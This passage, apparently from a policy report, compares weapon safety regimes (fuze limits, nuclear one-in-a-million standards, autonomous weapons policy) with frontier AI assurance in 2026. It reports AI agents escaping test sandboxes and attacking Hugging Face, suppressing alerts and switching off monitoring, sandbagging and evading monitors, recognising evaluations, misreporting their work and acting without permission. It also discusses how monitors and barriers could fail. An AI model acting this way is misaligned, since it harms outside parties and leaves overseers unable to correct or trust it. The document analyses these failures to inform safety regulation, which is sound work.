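The last figure comes from the same calculation as before. Suppose 10,000 drones each pass 100 civilian vehicles, and each wrongful attack kills two people. To keep expected deaths to three, as for a million fuzes, the drones can make an average of 1.5 errors in those million encounters. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate takes 2 million error-free encounters with realistic vehicles, weather and terrain.

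Fuze designers avoid that many trials by splitting the problem into independent parts and multiplying their failure rates. A single image classifier has no independent check whose failure rate could be multiplied by its own. Designers could add a different sensor, such as a radar that checks what the camera sees, and test the two separately. But a farm vehicle with a tank's shape and size might fool both, so the failures would not be independent.

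Nuclear weapons show that a limit does not have to be directly testable. Nobody can run three billion trials on a warhead, but its designers control everything inside it and can choose parts that fail in a known order. Much of the danger from an autonomous weapon depends on which people and vehicles happen to be nearby, and its designers cannot control that. No general figure would be reliable, so senior officials have to judge each weapon for a particular use.

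Difficulty of proof does not fully explain why the bars differ. The 1 percent limit on cluster munition duds was easier to test than the fuze limit, but the Pentagon gave it up anyway. Sandia's study group found no workable limit for scattered plutonium because designers could not have met one, which is a separate problem from proving compliance. If officials set numerical limits only for hazards that are easy to test, they will describe the rest with words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", and those hazards may get less money and attention even when they would kill more people.

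The number may instead be missing because the policy on autonomous weapons is new, dating only from 2012. The Pentagon's research into minimum reliability thresholds may yet produce limits. If the real obstacle is that reliability is hard to prove, limits will appear first for narrow tasks, such as shooting down missiles over the open sea, where there are few civilians to misidentify.

### Reasoned or reactive

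One view is that officials reasoned their way to these regimes. The fuze limits loosen as the shell moves away from its crew, as an analyst weighing the danger to the crew would recommend. Walske started from the whole stockpile and worked back to a limit for each weapon.

The other view is that each regime is a response to the last accident. Redington's remark that soldiers and civilians had paid for fuze requirements with their lives is an example. The dates give it some support:

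| Regime | Earlier event | Rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitive munitions | *Forrestal* fire, July 1967 | Navy policy, May 1984 | Nearly 17 years |
| Insensitive munitions | *Nimitz* fire, May 1981 | Navy policy, May 1984 | 3 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Thule crash, January 1968 | Walske letter, March 1968 | 7 weeks |
| Cluster munitions | War in Lebanon, 2006 | Pentagon policy, June 2008 | 2 years |
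| Autonomous weapons | Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | First directive, November 2012 | 9 years |

A short gap between an accident and a rule does not prove that the accident caused the rule. The discussions behind the Walske letter had begun before Thule, and the treaty negotiations probably influenced the cluster policy more directly than the war did. The Navy cited two decades of carrier fires when it finally acted, so a long gap doesn't rule out a connection. The first version of the fuze standard does not fit the reactive view, because the Navy issued it in June 1967, a month before the *Forrestal* fire.

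The strictest limits also don't match the highest death tolls. Conventional munitions accidents killed hundreds of Americans in the twentieth century and accidental nuclear explosions killed nobody, yet the nuclear limit is the strictest. Accidents seem to have determined when officials paid attention and to which hazard, but the rules they then wrote depended on what engineers could argue for. Convention also partly explains the figures, since the same round one in a million appears for fuzes, for warheads in accidents and for explosives set off at a single point.

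Insensitive munitions get attention late because, in Hayles's judgment, the political risk of ignoring them is low with the American public, allies and foreign governments until a major accident occurs, and potentially extreme afterward. He advised leaders to spend enough that an accident investigation would later find the amount justifiable. This rule is sensible for accidents that happen every decade or so, because leaders can use each one to correct their last estimate of how much is enough. But the first investigation of an accidental nuclear explosion would come after the loss of a city. Walske had no such accident to learn from when he wrote his letter, so he had to work from the number of weapons and from crashes that had not caused a nuclear explosion.

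## Frontier AI: the assurance it has now

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, wrote most of the safety rules that apply to it. They tightened or rewrote several of those rules in 2026, the same year AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. An agent is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

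### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were also supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test was scored.

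According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Their counts may therefore contain errors.

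On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI had told the state's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has the same problem. According to a headline on the page of Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, Anthropic's Claude also escaped testing and breached three companies.

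Eighty cases do not give a failure rate without the number of test runs. Eighty in 10,000 runs would be a rate of one in 125, while eighty in ten million would be one in 125,000.

### Misuse, unauthorised action and loss of control

Developers try to prevent three kinds of harm. Someone could misuse a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A model could do damage that nobody asked for, as the agents did in July. People could lose control of a system altogether if it evaded their attempts to monitor, correct or stop it.

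OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers these unevenly. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three "tracked" capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk qualifies for tracking only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards did not meet those criteria in 2025, so OpenAI studied them without setting thresholds. The July attack used a tracked capability, but the failure was closer to the untracked ones, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Requiring a risk to be measurable leaves out risks that are hard to measure, just as setting limits only for easily tested weapon hazards leaves out the other hazards.

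Researchers also disagree about how severe harm must be to count. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that one influential paper defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only if it causes that much damage. Fuze engineers do not have this problem because a fuze that arms early has failed even if nobody is nearby.

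### Thresholds of ability

The main policies set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how often it may cause harm. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels for a similar purpose, and Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels. Twelve companies published frameworks of this kind after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

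Feakins and colleagues compare these levels to the Safety Integrity Levels of other industries. Engineers in those industries assess a risk, work out how much to reduce it, and choose a matching level. The AI levels describe a dangerous ability and require safeguards against it, but "sufficiently minimize" does not specify how much to reduce the risk. That phrase leaves about as much to judgment as the "acceptable levels" of failure in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

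OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed shared industry limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist concedes that labs' perplexity figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

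### How a "Critical" rating worked

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies for that rating if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

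The rating affected the company's work over four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
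| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Began releasing it, with its advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers |

The rule's effects included delays and a restricted release, but OpenAI defined the threshold, ran the tests and judged the safeguards itself. It also learned how capable Astra was by testing it partway through development, whereas a fuze designer knows the limit before starting the design.

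### Evidence that a model is dangerous, and that it is safe

Showing that a model has a dangerous ability takes only a few successes. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried the model had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra did well on that too. Experts also watched it break through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system.

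Showing that the safeguards will hold is much harder, because that is a claim about rare failures. The evidence on Astra includes these results, with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison:

| Test | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of forbidden cyber requests designed to get past its training | 91.5% | 59% |
| Attempts to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned task | None | 56% of tests |
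| Unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets, in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |

The first two results are OpenAI's own. The Next Web reported the third in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Supply-chain attacks tamper with software other people will install. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (programs that detect and block harmful activity) switched off. OpenAI's break-in test also ran without cyber safeguards, so their absence does not explain why Astra looked much better than Sol in one test and much worse in the other. The result depends heavily on the situation testers choose.

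A refusal rate of 91.5 percent would be poor for a fuze lock. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI adds classifiers behind the refusals. If they missed one request in 100 and the two layers failed independently, only about one request in 1,200 would get through both. Independence is a large assumption, because a request written to fool the model may fool the classifiers too. OpenAI chose the test requests to be difficult, so ordinary users would get through less often.

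The clean result in the break-in test has the same limits as any other clean run. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. If all of them had been clean, the 3/*n* rule would rule out a rate of serious misbehaviour above about one in 18,000. Some were flagged, though Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

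Unlike a shell, an AI model can also recognise that it is being tested, and one that behaves well when it does may behave differently elsewhere. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra recognised it was being evaluated much more often than Sol did.

OpenAI's other main protection is automated monitoring of the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they cannot dismiss the alert within another 30. California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a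 half days, so a pause within an hour would be a great improvement.

Astra's chain of thought, however, is less revealing than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes complete acts of sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to hide, and that Astra breaks rules less often overall. But a model that learned to conceal bad behaviour during training could defeat both the training and the monitoring, which would be a common-cause failure.

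### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. The idea of applying them to AI spread from papers such as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

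On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, but it can reward cheating too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

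OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases. According to 卜's Chinese report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation for a training run must cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains the model, and how monitors would detect trouble. A member of another team then writes a dissent identifying holes in the argument, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If a new flaw undermines the argument, all the runs that depend on it have to stop.

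Feakins and his co-authors at the University of York, where safety cases are an established subject, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly start from a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing bad. In aerospace, they write, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. A traditional safety case also covers a system until it goes out of service.

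They also find weak arguments. In one AI example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests on test results, with no explanation of why those results prove it. They warn of "paper safety", where a document confirms a decision that somebody has already made. Their alternative starts from the claim that the model will not lead to catastrophe and splits it by hazard, such as help with weapons or hidden misaligned goals. Evidence about each hazard comes from development, deployment and the period after release.

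Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, has a different objection. He thinks safety cases are bad for people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues at York reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

The OpenAI procedure addresses some of this. It applies before and during training, and the written dissent helps guard against paper safety. But according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it covers only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. The York paper criticises dividing a model's safety case into separate stages. A more basic difficulty is that AI developers often cannot predict what their design decisions will do, whereas aerospace engineers can predict the effects of most of theirs. Even a complete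 safety case in the traditional form might therefore rest on weak evidence. The York researchers expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

### Who decides

The developer decides whether its own protections are sufficient. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group can review them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In 2025, Anthropic's policy sent high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind used internal councils, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

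Outsiders gained some access in November. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their safeguards, whether models try to do so in tests or internal use, and whether monitors would notice.
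- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training.

Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can also explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. He considers the assessors credible but finds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety group, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the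 assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper.

Even with full access, the assessors would report their findings but not give approval. The four organisations' published terms do not include a power to stop a training run or a release. By contrast, an Army fuze board can withhold a certificate, and the Department of Energy has a vote on the safety of nuclear weapon systems.

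### What the law adds

Much of the law relies on the companies' own documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that new legislation increasingly builds these documents into reporting requirements. Such a law can hold a company to its rules, but the company still writes those rules.

OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and goes beyond the legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, and it covers unreleased ones only in some cases, for risks from models evading oversight. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during training and testing.

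The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine the companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a measure, SB 315.

California's lawsuit relies on older and more general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It asks the court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. An order to change how it trains models would matter far more. No court has ruled on the allegations.

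The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, and that OpenAI cited this commitment when it announced the four assessors.

### Rewriting the rule instead of waiving it

An AI company can rewrite a requirement instead of waiving it, which leaves no record that any particular model failed to meet it. A military waiver keeps the requirement in force for every other weapon, and somebody can later count the waivers.

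METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies committed developers to halt development if their safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic weakened its commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, dated February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful ones. But the condition also makes safety depend on what competitors do, whereas the Pentagon holds its fuzes to the same limit even if another country's are worse.

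In August, eleven days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it was revising its Preparedness Framework. The timing looks suspicious, though OpenAI then rated Astra Critical under the existing definition, so the revision did not affect that rating. Companies also have good reasons to change policies they wrote before they had much evidence, and publishing a revision with reasons is better than keeping a strict rule that everyone ignores.

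The Pentagon did the same thing when it replaced its cluster munitions policy in 2017. For insensitive munitions, the services instead kept the rule and had to list every weapon that did not meet it. An AI company could likewise keep its rule and publish which requirement a model did not meet, who accepted the risk and when the exception would expire.

A company that drops a promise to pause may still slow down. According to InfoCom, Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to any incident. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese site IT之家, reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got past its network restrictions on 20 September.

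### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

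The company kept to its standard here, at some cost. But the standard was a comparison with the previous model, much as the Army required candidates to replace TNT to do at least as well as TNT. It stops models from getting worse but doesn't show whether the earlier model was safe enough. The cancellation was also easier than it might have been. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and Altman described the decision as normal business, since the new model would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers badly want and that fails only on safety.

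### Beside the four weapon regimes

Frontier AI most resembles autonomous weapons, but no weapon regime matches it on every question:

| Question | Frontier AI at the end of 2026 | Nearest weapon regime | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event must not happen? | Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, harm that nobody asked for, loss of control | Nuclear weapons, where the standards cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents | A warhead does not look for ways around its locks |
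| What limit applies? | Thresholds of ability, then safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | Autonomous weapons, with failures at "acceptable levels" | AI thresholds state which abilities trigger stricter safeguards |
| What evidence counts? | Capability tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards), simulations, early safety cases | Autonomous weapons, with realistic tests and no pass mark | A model may recognise the test |
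| Who approves? | The developer's executives, with oversight by its board | None | Every weapon regime has an approver outside the program |
| How are exceptions made? | The developer revises its policy | Insensitive munitions, where officials approve two-year plans | No list shows which models missed which requirement |

Containing models during training is closer to nuclear practice. Sandia stopped trying to predict everything a burning warhead might do and put its critical parts behind a barrier. Similarly, OpenAI no longer trains frontier models with live internet access. It separates them from the network at several levels and has its strongest models try to break out, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). IT之家 reports that staff can now stop the models' output within 35 seconds of giving the order, through a control independent of the individual research task. Engineers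 can test such barriers without knowing what a model would try to do.

Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, it gains access to more of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, and safety depends more on training and monitoring. According to the lawsuit, as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

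## Which tier frontier AI should fall into

In the United States, no outside body has to approve frontier AI, and there is no numerical limit on its failures. Some critics want limits like those for nuclear weapons. Others would apply the standards engineers use for dangerous machinery, or a scale that rises with a model's abilities and uses. Officials who worry about losing a race with China want as little delay as possible.

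### The nuclear tier, with the developer proving its case

*Affirmative safety* sets out the strict position. A regulator would list the catastrophes it wants to prevent and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to show that their work stays below those limits. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 each for AI-enabled biological weapons, major cyberattacks and widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power.

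The limits apply to each developer but have no time period. If they were yearly, ten developers that just met the limit for loss of control would together carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 in 200 over fifty years. The whole US nuclear stockpile, at one in a billion per warhead, carries a risk of about 1 in 270,000 over the weapons' lifetimes. The AI limit is therefore looser, though losing control of AI could kill more people than any single warhead could.

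Later writers have also called for limits set in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that several of those on domestic regulation call for such limits.

One objection is that no developer could supply the proof, so the rule would amount to a ban on frontier models. *Affirmative safety* suggests three sources of evidence: what a model does, how it works inside, and how the developer trained it. Behaviour is weak evidence if a model can recognise a test. To check the developer's tools for inspecting a model's internals, testers could assemble 100 models that give identical answers, some of which follow instructions only when they expect to be watched. The developer would have to pick out the deceptive ones from their internal workings alone. By the 3/*n* rule, it would have to catch about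 300 deceptive models in a row to show that its tools miss fewer than one in 100. Models that researchers make deceptive on purpose may also be easier to catch than models that become deceptive by accident.

The paper conceded in 2024 that research on model internals had not produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) still found no methods that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

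Supporters can reply that ignorance is a risk the public should not have to bear. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had eroded on earlier flights without a disaster. He saw the erosion as a warning that engineers did not understand the equipment. Regulators often expect even crib makers to show that their products are safe.

This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, but it does not determine what the number should be. Warhead designers also have to convince sceptical reviewers, yet Sandia's engineers stopped assigning probabilities in their safety analyses.

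### The standards that already exist

Khlaaf and Myers West think AI needs no scale of its own. They want foundation models (general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) to meet the same established risk limits that military and other critical systems already have to meet, when the models are used in those roles.

One such scale is the Safety Integrity Level, which limits how often a safeguard may fail when it is needed. Level 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so Level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Suppose a company's agents would break out of their test environment ten times a year if nothing stopped them, and a regulator would tolerate one escape in 500 years. The barrier must then stop all but one attempt in 5,000, which is Level 3. About 15,000 attempts without an escape would support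 the claim that it does. GPT-6 Astra's refusals, which failed in 8.5 percent of deliberately difficult cases, would reach only Level 1.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much risk is tolerable. They follow Chauncey Starr, who thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life, and a design target of one per 100 million. For 340 million Americans, those rates would mean 34,000 deaths a year and about three, and engineering tests can't determine which is tolerable.

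They also reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in ways that people do not. They criticise how AI companies use safety cases, arguing that a safety case shows that a system meets a target and so cannot also be the source of that target.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that an evaluation means little without a specific use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no test exists for vehicles in general. Tying evaluation to a use is a weakness when the danger arises before anyone has chosen one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, with no customer or mission. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote in April 2025, before that attack, and dismissed claims about autonomous AI as speculative.

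Their method can still cover the case if regulators treat the test environment as a system in its own right. Its hazard list would include "an agent reaches the internet", and engineers could measure the barrier against a limit, as in the example above.

### Tiers by capability and use

A graded scheme would put more scrutiny on more dangerous models and uses. AI companies' own policies grade models by ability, while the EU's AI Act draws on product safety law and grades AI by the risk of its use. In some of the works that Hatz reviewed, private auditors would examine a company's management and security, and a public body would evaluate the models themselves where safety depends on them.

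A model's use can change. A customer can turn a chat model into an agent by connecting it to a browser and a company's files. A developer could also describe a powerful model as a writing assistant and get a lighter review.

Regulators could respond by approving a configuration, meaning a model together with its tools, permissions and users. An Army fuze certificate similarly covers one design in one weapon. Connecting new tools would then require a new approval. This approach does not help if someone steals the model, because the thief can ignore its permissions. Protection against theft therefore has to depend on the worst a thief could do with the model, regardless of its approved use.

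### Light review for the sake of the race

On 23 September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, rejected calls to slow AI development. He accepted that any new technology carries risks but called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. On the same day Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI until safeguards are in place.

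Stanley's argument is strongest where American restraint would not stop the danger. If a rival builds the same capability a few months later, a pause reduces only the risk of an American accident, and it may leave the United States with weaker defences.

Khlaaf and Myers West answer that the United States developed its first methods of nuclear risk analysis in the middle of an arms race. They also think lax standards help adversaries. Commercial models bring new weaknesses into military systems, because an enemy may be able to tamper with the models' training data or components. A model the Pentagon fields quickly could then give the enemy a way into its networks.

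The Cold War example is only partly convincing. Carl Walske understood that his 1968 limits would add no time or cost to weapons programs, whereas requiring a proof that nobody can yet supply could delay AI for years. But Stanley also said that American companies are ahead and will stay ahead. A country with a secure lead can spend more time on review than one that is behind.

Theory gives some support to both sides. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In this model, spending on safety can also increase total risk if it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

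McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, revives a Cold War idea that avoids an all-or-nothing choice. One power voluntarily takes a step to reduce risk and keeps trying to get the others to reciprocate. He thinks the EU is the most likely to start, partly because it is behind and would gain from a slower race.

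### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also software, which is hard to detect, and private companies build it. Experts disagree about its dangers, and it changes quickly. McNamara reports the complaint that old treaties distract governments from designing rules that suit AI.

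Hatz reviews these objections but still finds that the comparison can be useful without close similarity, because nuclear history provides concepts, examples of failure and precedents for ambitious proposals. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. McNamara similarly finds some parallels irrelevant and others valuable.

Most of the critics' objections concern treaties and international agencies, and apply less to borrowing engineering methods. Only one of the four groups of works in Hatz's review is about domestic safety rules, and its nuclear precedent is mainly the power plant. A reactor is in some ways a better comparison for AI than a warhead, because a reactor, like an AI model, has to run continuously to be useful, while a warhead stays locked for nearly all its life.

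*Affirmative safety* notes that reactor designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. A hundred reactors that just met this limit would have one damaged core a century on average. Regulators can accept this because further barriers, including a containment building, stand between a damaged core and the public.

Fujimoto and Benz raise a harder problem, which is that no instrument can tell a dangerous AI model from a safe one the way nuclear inspectors can tell weapons apart. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, they measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

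### A billion tasks a year

A frontier model may be used as often as fuzes are and have the potential to do as much harm as nuclear weapons. Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for frontier models. If 2 million people each gave it ten tasks a week, it would handle about a billion tasks a year.

Suppose that society would tolerate a one-in-a-million chance each year that the model causes a catastrophe. If the tasks are independent, the limit for each one is

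10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵,

or one in a quadrillion. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need three quadrillion tasks without a catastrophe, which would take 95 years at a million tests a second.

Most tasks could not cause a catastrophe, however badly the model did them. If only one in 100,000 gives it an opening, such as access to a power company's network, then 10,000 tasks a year matter and the limit for each is one in 10 billion. Direct testing would still take 30 billion trials, so engineers would have to test several layers of protection separately, as they do with fuze locks:

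| Event | Assumed chance per dangerous task | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempts something catastrophic | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| The monitor misses the attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| The network barrier fails to stop it | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| All three together, if independent | 1 in 10 billion | 36,000 in total |

A company could run 36,000 trials in a day, but they would have about a 96 percent chance of missing a fault that defeats all three layers in one dangerous task in a million. At 10,000 dangerous tasks a year, such a fault would create a yearly risk of 10,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the limit.

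Shared faults are more likely in frontier AI than in a fuze. A fuze's setback lock has no information about its spin lock, but a capable model may learn about its monitor and wait to act until the barrier is also weak. The attempt and the failure to stop it would then have the same cause.

### Copies that fail together

Dividing the risk by the number of tasks can mislead in either direction. Imagine 1,000 agents, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of serious failure this year. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, about one agent will fail, and staff can probably deal with it. If all the agents share a single flaw that has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing, most likely none will fail, but there is a small chance that all 1,000 will fail on the same day.

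If a catastrophe happens only when many copies fail at once, the per-task limit is too strict for independent errors, because one failure would not be enough. It also does nothing about the shared flaw. An approximate formula for the yearly risk is

risk ≈ *Np* + *c*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *p* the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe independently, and *c* the chance that a shared flaw causes one. With *Np* at one in a million and *c* at one in 10,000, the risk is 101 times the limit. Making every task ten times safer would reduce it by less than one percent.

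A yearly limit on the probability of catastrophe across a model's whole deployment is more meaningful than a limit per task. Evidence that a model meets such a limit is scarce, because each release is only one trial. At 95 percent confidence, a company that has released 50 models without a catastrophe can rule out only rates above about 6 percent per release. Even that assumes the next model resembles the earlier ones.

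Developers can reduce *c* by releasing a model to a few users first and by not giving the same model several critical jobs. They can also limit the most dangerous abilities to a small group, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber skills. The Air Force reduced risk in the same way when it ended its airborne patrols.

### Which nuclear design principles carry over

The main principles of warhead safety all have counterparts for AI, but each loses something in the transfer:

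| Principle | In a warhead | For an AI system | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A metal barrier around the parts that start a detonation | Separate networks and no open internet access | A model has to exchange information to be useful |
| Incompatibility | A stronglink opens only to a coded signal that no accident would produce | A key that a person must enter before a dangerous action | The model may trick the person |
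| Inoperability | A weaklink fails before the barrier does | Access and computing time that expire unless someone renews them | Copies elsewhere keep working |
| Independence | Two stronglinks with different codes | Monitors from different makers, and simple fixed rules | Models that learned from similar text may share blind spots |

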